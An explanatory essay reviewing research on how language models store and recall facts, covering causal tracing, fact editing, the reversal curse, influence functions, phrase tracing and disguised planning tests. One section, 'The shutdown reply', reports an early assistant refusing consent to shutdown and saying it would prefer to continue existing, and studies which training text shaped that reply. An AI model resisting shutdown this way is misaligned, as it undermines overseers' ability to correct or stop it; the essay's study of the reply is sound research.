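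The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, only about 3.5% of the time did a value's top-ranked next word match the word that followed the passage its key responded to most strongly. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so the values do carry information about the next word, but few of them simply pair a context with a word. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single memory. In this small model, prediction looked much more like the smoothing version of the retrieval claim than the copying version.

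### The path from subject to answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the point where a particular fact enters the calculation. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the network three times:

1. The network processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer.
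3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved vector. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector was carrying the information.

They ran this test with 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward layers.

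In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced the remaining steps, using about 1,200 facts on each of two models. In the early layers, attention combines the parts of the subject's name at its last token, and the feed-forward layers add attributes of the subject. The researchers saw this by converting the vector at that token into words, as if it were the model's final output. For "Iron Man", the top words included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject came from Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off the early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

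A token's vector can depend only on earlier tokens, so all this happens before the network processes the question. The vector at "Needle" therefore contains a mixture of things associated with the tower, whatever the prompt goes on to ask. The words "is in the city of" affect the vector at the final token, and in the middle and upper layers attention from that token picks out the attribute that fits. Blocking this step lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The step selects from many candidates, since before it the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's vector.

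### What later work corrected

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the facts a model recalls. They treated one feed-forward matrix W as a memory and computed a new matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value v* for one key k* (Ŵk* = v*) while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of reworded prompts. This looked like strong evidence that they had found where the facts were stored.

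If an edit works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best in the layer where causal tracing finds that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and found almost no relation between where causal tracing located a fact and where edits worked best. Edits worked in nearly every layer except the last, and many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that people usually edited. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override a fact, but not that the layer stores it.

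The last step also involves more than a single lookup. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several mechanisms contribute separately to the answer. Some heads extract an attribute of the subject even when it is irrelevant to the prompt, so they promote "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads respond to the relation and promote many countries, whoever the subject is. The right answer usually scores highest because it is the one that both groups promote. Most of this evidence comes from a model with 2.8 billion weights, and the relation heads may depend more on the subject in larger models.

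Where facts are stored also varies between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), GPT-type models rely mainly on early feed-forward layers, while Alibaba's Qwen models rely more on attention. Researchers still use the key-value picture, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says a feed-forward layer can be interpreted as "a knowledge retrieval module", among other ways. But the original finding was about patterns in text. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes how later researchers stretched it into the claim that particular neurons store facts such as the capital of Canada.

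### What recall shares with retrieval, and what it lacks

A network's recall resembles retrieval in two ways. It finds things by matching content, as a search engine does when it looks for similar meanings, and it relies on associations stored during training.

There is even a formal link to the training text, which *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) sets out. In plain gradient descent, each training step t changes a layer's weight matrix by a correction eₜ multiplied by the input xₜ that the layer received at that step. If W₀ is the matrix before training, the trained layer's output for a new input x is

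Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x)

The layer in effect compares x with every training input and adds up the corrections, giving more weight to those from inputs that resemble x. So Shalizi's description of pooling across training contexts holds exactly for a single layer. But it also holds for any linear layer trained this way, including one in a network that has learned to multiply, so it can't show that an answer was looked up rather than computed.

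A network has no separate records because it keeps only the sum W, and nobody can recover the individual terms from it. Changing one fact can therefore change related ones, unlike changing one field in a database. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also wrote that he had collaborated with the surgeon Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine.

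The sum doesn't include a reference to a source either, so a model can name the law report that contains a judgment only if it has also learned which report that is.

The network also has no built-in way to return an empty result. A feed-forward memory can contribute zero, but attention weights always add up to 1, and so do the final probabilities. The network therefore always produces a next token, even if it has learned nothing about *Pell v. Marlow Drainage Board*.

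### The reversal curse

Recall also depends on the order in which the training text states a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) with invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts that always gave the name first and 30 that always gave the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. They then asked the model about every fact in both directions.

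| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and adding other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help.

The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and post-training may have made the model less likely to discuss private individuals. However, Llama models without such post-training had the same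 weakness.

A model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can easily answer that B is A, so the reversal curse comes from what training writes into the weights. A training step on "A is B" makes B more likely after A but doesn't train the model to produce A after B. Meng and colleagues' edits also worked in only one direction, so changing a fact both ways took two edits.

This result shows that a network can learn a fact without drawing a simple inference from it, which supports people who doubt that training produces understanding. But it also suggests that the network doesn't work like a search engine. A search engine keeps the whole page, so a search for either name will find any page that names Cruise's mother.

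Standard training still produces the curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found accuracy near zero on reversed facts, even though most of the other facts in the training set appeared in both orders. Training a model to fill in hidden words helped, but only when the hidden words sometimes included the name it would later have to produce. On invented celebrities, a version of this method for ordinary language models raised accuracy to 45%. Inside the network, the two directions still looked like separate entries, with no simple transformation from one to the other. (The researchers examined small models and looked only for linear transformations.)

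In large commercial models, the reversal curse mostly affects facts that the corpus states in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even the largest corpus will contain such facts, since most facts are rare. They propose also training on every text in reverse, while keeping names intact. The best figures for models from 2025 come from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google Research and the Technion. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. This gap is far smaller than GPT-4's, but the two tests used different facts, and many of those in the newer test probably appear in the corpus in both orders.

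### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

Calderon and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model's wrong answers come from facts it never stored or facts it stored but can't recall. An ordinary quiz can't distinguish these, because the answer is wrong in both cases. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways.

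To check whether a model had *encoded* a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the word that completes the fact. The model had to continue the passage or answer a question about it, without writing any reasoning first. The fact counted as encoded if most of the model's eight attempts at either task were right. To check whether the model *knew* the fact, the researchers left out the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. The fact counted as known if the model got most attempts right on each of the four questions. They ran this second test both with and without reasoning.

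GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. With reasoning, they still failed on 11% to 12%. Increasing a model's size mainly improved its storage of facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

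The definitions probably exaggerate the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one test out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all four only 66% of the time. The original passage may also help the model guess, although the researchers tried to choose hard-to-guess facts.

Comparisons that use the same definition on both sides avoid the first problem and show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited. Rare facts were therefore usually in the weights but harder to recall from the question alone. Even these rare facts appear in Wikipedia, so the figures provide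 little evidence about a case as obscure as *Pell*.

Reasoning let models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of facts they had not encoded. None of the questions needs several steps of inference, so the researchers conclude that the extra text mainly helps the model retrieve what it has stored. Reasoning also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. One likely explanation is that the model can write down a candidate answer and then use the association in the direction it learned. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since models that were shown the candidates did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones.

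Recall and reasoning can work together, so answers can't be divided simply into retrieved and reasoned ones. For example, a model can write a paragraph of reasoning that serves only to help it recall a name.

### Removing the weights behind memorised text

If recall and reasoning relied on entirely separate machinery, it should be possible to damage one without affecting the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire came close to doing this in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

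Their method depends on how sharply prediction errors rise when the weights change slightly in a given direction. For a memorised passage, errors rise sharply in some directions, but these directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when averaged over about 20 million tokens. Directions that many texts depend on stay steep. The researchers split the feed-forward matrices in three upper layers into components, removed the flat ones and compared the model's accuracy before and after.

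| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model almost stopped reciting, but its logic was as good as before. In one logic task, it had to apply the rules of an invented language explained in the prompt, which it can't have done by recalling facts. Some of the factual questions were the same in both rows. Removing the components hardly affected the model's ability to find an answer in the prompt, but it did impair its ability to produce one from memory. The reversal curse shows the same difference, since models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

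Still, the table shows a gradual decline, and most factual recall survived. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The model seems to recall frequently mentioned facts using components it also needs for other things, and to rely more on dedicated components for rare facts.

Arithmetic is the hardest result to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many sums and lost them in the edit. Merullo and colleagues point out that the removed components could equally contain precise mechanisms for calculation that few other tasks use. Their method ranks components by how widely the model uses them, so a procedure used only for arithmetic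 would look much the same as a memorised paragraph.

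## Tracing answers back to training text

Researchers have also studied recall by starting with one answer and estimating how much each training document contributed to it. Shalizi uses this work to support the retrieval claim. In his slides, which DeLong reposted, he writes under the heading "GenAI is information retrieval" that with the right tools and access, "we can quantify the influence of each training document on every response".

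### What an influence function measures

The most direct test would be to compare models trained with and without a document, as in counterfactual memorisation, but repeating this for a whole corpus would take far too much computation. An *influence function* estimates the result from a single trained model by calculating how the output would change if the document counted for slightly more in training. Statisticians have used such functions since the 1970s.

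Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N documents. The loss L(z, θ) is low when the model predicts document z well. If document zₘ gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises a slightly different sum:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(zₘ, θ)

At the minimum, the slope of this sum is zero in every direction. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

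H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(zₘ, θ*) = 0

Here ∇, the gradient, lists the slopes with respect to each weight, and H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how quickly predictions of the whole corpus get worse as the weights move away from the minimum. Solving for the change in the weights and multiplying by the gradient of an output score f gives

influence of zₘ on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ*)

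For a language model, f is usually the log probability of an answer given the prompt. From right to left, the formula's terms describe which direction the document pushes the weights, how the rest of the corpus limits their movement, and how that movement changes the probability of the answer.

The formula also works for much simpler estimates. Suppose the model is a single number θ, and the loss for a person of height x is (θ − x)²/2. The best value, θ*, is the average height, H is 1, and the influence of a person of height xₘ on θ is xₘ − θ*. If 100 people average 170 cm, the formula predicts that adding someone of 190 cm will raise the average by (190 − 170)/100 = 0.2 cm. The true figure is 20/101, or about 0.198 cm.

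### Approximations for large models

For a model with 52 billion weights, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to compute or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it for Anthropic models of up to that size. They treated the network's layers as independent, built each layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices, and considered only the feed-forward layers.

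The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with a related matrix that always has an inverse. With this change, the method instead estimates what would happen if the finished model were adjusted slightly to fit a document better, while keeping its weights and other outputs close to their current values. This estimate would probably miss a document's role in forming a complex mechanism earlier in training.

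Computing gradients for the whole corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers scanned about 10 million sequences for most of their examples. They may have missed sequences with more influence than any they found. A score of 1 means adding one more copy of a sequence to the corpus would multiply the probability of the answer by e, about 2.7.

### The shutdown reply

In Shalizi's example, someone asked an early version of Anthropic's assistant whether it consented to being shut down. It refused, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". Grosse and colleagues took four pretrained models, all smaller than the assistant's, and looked for the training sequences that made this reply more likely.

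In the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential sequence came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. In it, the computer Hal says it enjoys working with human beings, and a crew member suspects it is lonely. The next sequence described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Neither shares much wording with the reply. In the smallest model, with 810 million weights, the top sequences shared words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing".

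As the models grew, the influential sequences for other examples changed in the same way. For a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, an influential sequence for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that held up an elevator. The top two for the largest model were a worked trigonometry problem and a passage that calculates average numbers of friends. In the smallest model, English sequences that influenced the shutdown reply had almost no effect on its Korean and Turkish translations, but their effect grew with model size.

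The influence was unevenly spread, but no document dominated. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight answers plotted. Removing the passage from Clarke's novel would have made the shutdown reply, which is more than 50 words long, only slightly less likely, so the novel is not the reply's source the way a law report is the source of a holding.

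To check that the method could detect recitation, the researchers tried famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address and the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. For each passage, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly the same words as the passage itself. They found nothing similar for the assistant's ordinary replies, which counts against the copying version of the retrieval claim.

The shutdown result fits Shalizi's view that a model told to be an agent writes what usually follows such a description. Grosse and colleagues also think the reply came from fairly abstract imitation, and they found no influential sequences about complex planning. They call this weak evidence, because a planning ability learned from many documents might not show up in any one of them.

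Influence also depended on word order. The researchers invented Zorald Pfaff, first president of the Republic of Astrobia, and wrote test sentences about him. Sentences that gave the office before the name strongly influenced the model's answer to a prompt asking for the name. When the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and deleting the office did not change it, so the remaining influence came only from the name. This is the reversal curse, observed in the influence of training text.

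### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare factual recall with mathematical reasoning. The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) from the models' pretraining corpus. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points, writing out its steps for the mathematical ones. For each question, the researchers ranked the documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

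| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

(The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure.)

The second row would mean little if the sample contained none of the mathematical answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained a step of the answer but ranked below the top 500. They found only three such steps for slopes and equations, so the comparison is much weaker there.

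Their better evidence is that a document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others too, even though the numbers were different. This overlap was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Documents that gave the formula for a slope, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), or a program that computes it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason in a way that is "unlike retrieval" and draws on documents that demonstrate a procedure.

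They also consider the opposite explanation, that the documents that matter most for reasoning might be so rare that their small sample of the corpus missed them. They think this is unlikely, because the models would then depend on rare documents to multiply small numbers. That is a good reply for arithmetic. A more serious gap today is that they left out post-training, where current reasoning models learn much of their method.

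Even for facts, the documents that most influence a model's answer are often not the ones that state it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the entire 160-billion-token training corpus of a model with 8 billion weights. They compared an influence method with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact. The influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model, which the researchers measured by training the model for one more step on each passage and checking how much more likely the right answer became. Many of the passages it found only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer suits a question. The two methods' results became more similar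 as models grew and trained on more text.

In the most controlled study so far, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on Wikipedia, then trained another after removing sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless the name was very common. The first network had learned about 660 of the facts they tested. The second got 261 of those wrong but still chose the right answer from a list of candidates for the other 60%. It may have inferred some answers from related facts or guessed from common ones, and the filter may have missed some sentences.

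For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influence functions would have found those sentences. Only 19% of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which estimated influence only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. Patterns across many questions, like those Ruis and colleagues found, are therefore more trustworthy than the rank of a single document, such as Clarke's novel.

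### Matching phrases

A simpler way to trace an answer is to search the corpus for its exact words. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that can do this for trillions of tokens. The engine lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the engine can find them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it has to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

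*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this engine to trace the answers of the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, including the post-training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about 23 for an average answer, and shows up to ten documents for each. In one example, it found the model's statement that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair" on web pages. In another, the model worked on a competition problem and calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace traced that step to the post-training data.

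A match shows only that the model could have learned the phrase from the corpus. As with "John Doe" in the murder sentence, the model might have written the same words even if it had never seen the matching documents. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

The lack of a match also proves little. A phrase search for the shutdown reply would probably not find Clarke's novel. With code, renaming variables is enough to hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did badly on renamed snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match.

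The position of the matches can also mislead. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decision. This doesn't show that the model drew on training text for its reasoning but not for its decision, because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it and would contain few of the matches in any case.

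Phrase matching is most useful for rare names. If the complete corpus never mentions *Pell v. Marlow Drainage Board* under any spelling, the model can't have learned the holding from a report of the case, and the lawyer should assume the model made it up. The lawyer can check this only for models with public training data, which the leading commercial models don't have.

### Arithmetic and common numbers

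Another way to study dependence on training text is to count. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile, a public corpus of 800 gigabytes. They then gave arithmetic questions to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that had trained on it. The first number in each question was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They compared accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth. These are the results when the prompt included two solved examples:

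| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap between common and uncommon numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points |

Accuracy on multiplication was more than 20 percentage points higher for 24 than for the less common 23. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well on both. Even the uncommon numbers appear in the Pile millions of times. The gap nearly disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end.

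These results suggest that GPT-J doesn't multiply reliably, but they don't prove that it looked up its answers. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by any method. According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), Singh and Strouse showed in 2024 that the way software splits numbers into tokens also affects a leading model's accuracy and produces systematic errors.

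A number's frequency in the training text could also affect a model that does calculate. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) shows that a number's value can be read almost perfectly from its input vector. The precision of these vectors explained a large share of the models' errors in simple arithmetic. If training gives rarer numbers less precise vectors, a model would make more mistakes with them even when using a sound procedure.

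Later models do better, especially when they write out their work. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with and without long reasoning did excellently on addition, but those that used little or no reasoning did very poorly on multiplication. Reasoning models did better on multiplication but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, which looks more like working through a procedure than looking up a product. These scores don't show whether later models still do worse with uncommon numbers.

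### What influence can show about retrieval

Anything that learns from data depends on the data, whether it stores examples or learns a rule from them, so traceable influence doesn't make a model a retrieval system. Each person's height affects a group's average, for example, but calculating the average doesn't retrieve anyone's height. Similarly, a pupil who learned multiplication from a different textbook might make different mistakes. Traceable influence does support the access version of the claim, because it connects a model's answers with the people whose writing shaped them.

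The spread of influence across training text also doesn't settle whether a model is retrieving its answer. The most influential sequence for the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, even though the model was reciting. So many pages quote the sentence that one more copy probably makes almost no difference. Ruis and colleagues had expected influence to be more concentrated for facts than for reasoning, but in their larger model it was slightly more concentrated for reasoning.

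It is more informative to ask which documents matter, and whether they matter for one question or for many. Suppose a model correctly answers that 23 × 18 = 414:

| How the model gets the answer | Documents with the most influence | Effect of removing every document that states this product |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls this product | Those that state it | The model loses this answer but keeps others |
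| It pools similar products | Those with the same or nearby numbers | The answer becomes less reliable, especially if the numbers are rare |
| It multiplies | Worked multiplications with any numbers | Almost none |

The overlap that Ruis and colleagues found between questions with different numbers fits the last row best, while GPT-J's results seem to fit the second row better. The two studies may not conflict, since Ruis and colleagues chose tasks on which their models were at least 80% accurate, and GPT-J got most multiplications wrong. A model may depend on particular numbers until it has learned a general method. GPT-J's gap was smaller for addition than for multiplication, which is consistent with this, although its higher accuracy on addition also leaves less room for a gap.

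The last column describes the strongest test, because it relies on retraining instead of an estimate. But researchers must remove only the particular answer and leave other examples of the skill. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that used a certain grammatical pattern, their larger networks fell to about chance on three of the four patterns tested. This shows the networks had learned the patterns from those sentences, but not whether they had stored the sentences or worked out a rule. Retraining a large commercial model this way would cost too much, but testers can get a similar effect by writing new problems whose answers are unlikely to be in the corpus.

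## Tests on altered problems that recall alone cannot solve

The easiest way for researchers to write a new problem is to keep the structure of a familiar one and change surface details such as the names, numbers or wording. A model that applies the rules can still follow the same steps, but one that relies on remembered solutions loses the cues for recalling them. If accuracy drops, researchers usually conclude that the model depended on familiar text.

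### One problem in three vocabularies

Kambhampati's group based its tests on Blocksworld, a standard exercise in automated planning. A hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In an example from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), a blue block sits on an orange one, with a red and a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the blue one, which takes four steps: lift the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and put it on the blue one.

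A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but replaces the words with unrelated ones:

| Action | What must hold first | What it makes true | What it makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack x | Province x, Planet x, Harmony | Pain x | Province x, Planet x, Harmony |
| Succumb x | Pain x | Province x, Planet x, Harmony | Pain x |
| Overcome x from y | Province y, Pain x | Harmony, Province x, x craves y | Province y, Pain x |
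| Feast x from y | x craves y, Province x, Harmony | Pain x, Province y | x craves y, Province x, Harmony |

At the start, b craves c, Harmony holds, Planet holds for a, c and d, and Province holds for a, b and d. The goal is for c to crave b.

Nothing here suggests blocks, but a patient reader can solve it by working backwards. Only Overcome creates a craving, so the last step must be Overcome c from b, which needs Province b and Pain c. Attack c would produce Pain c, but it needs Province c, which is missing. Feast b from c supplies Province c but removes Harmony and Province b, and Succumb b restores both. The plan is therefore Feast, Succumb, Attack, Overcome, which are the same four steps as before. ("Harmony" means that the hand is empty, "Province" that nothing lies on the block, and "Pain" that the hand is holding it.)

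A third version uses random strings, so that Feast becomes "wio5amhq7814n006". Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program that uses names only to tell things apart, solved all 600 test problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

### Planning scores since GPT-4

GPT-4 had solved about 30% of the plain problems, more than earlier models. Kambhampati writes in a column for Communications of the ACM that his group disguised the problems to find out whether GPT-4 was planning or had only become better at approximate retrieval. The table shows how many problems several models solved, out of 600 with three to five blocks each, when the prompt included no worked example.

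| Model | Plain words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

(GPT-4's zero comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), and the other figures from Valmeekam and colleagues.)

*PlanBench* (2022), which introduced the test set, attributes GPT-4's success on the plain version to pattern matching, because reasoning "should have been robust" to a change of names. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues also conclude in *Position* (2024) that such models were probably retrieving plans approximately.

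Valmeekam and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a dictionary that translated the strange words back into blocks and hands. It solved 10% of these problems, compared with a third of the plain ones. If it could translate the words, it should have done about equally well on both. Unfamiliar wording can't easily explain the gap, because the dictionary was in the prompt.

o1-preview was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, and it solved more than half of the problems with misleading words. Valmeekam and colleagues had called earlier models "approximate retrievers", but they called this one an "approximate reasoner". Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found a similar drop on delivery problems, from 94% with the usual names to 52% with random ones. The model had other weaknesses too. Even in plain words, it solved only 26 of 110 problems that needed at least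 20 steps. Given 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 of them and wrote out an impossible plan for 54, much as a model may state a holding for a case it has learned nothing about.

Newer models lose much less performance when problems are altered. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, since updated with 2026 models, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, far harder than the earlier ones, with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string. The models could not use tools.

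| Solver | Solved with usual names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 | 0 |

A model might still recognise a disguised problem and recall how to solve the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, from the structure of the rules. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its score, because the number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the four kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised.

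Results for smaller models vary widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on four of the older test sets, two of them disguised. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports 0% on both disguised versions of Blocksworld for language models that write the plan directly. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, far more than for the plain version.

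### Other bases, unlikely answers and irrelevant details

Several studies from 2023 and 2024 altered problems in other ways. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed an assumption behind a familiar task, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100, not 89, because carrying starts at nine. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. It still got some of the altered tasks right, which suggests that it had learned part of a general method.

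In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, altered school word problems. Changing only the numbers lowered accuracy. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered it far more, by up to 65%. One problem about picking kiwis added that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five.

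The best models now do much better on trick questions. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick and common-sense questions, lists a score of 81.9% for Claude Fable and 83.7% for people without special training. Only nine people took the test, so this is close to a tie. An earlier statement on the SimpleBench website, that people outperformed every model tested, is now crossed out.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

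*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a later Apple study that shares four of *GSM-Symbolic*'s six authors, altered the size of problems instead of their wording. It gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of disks, but the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

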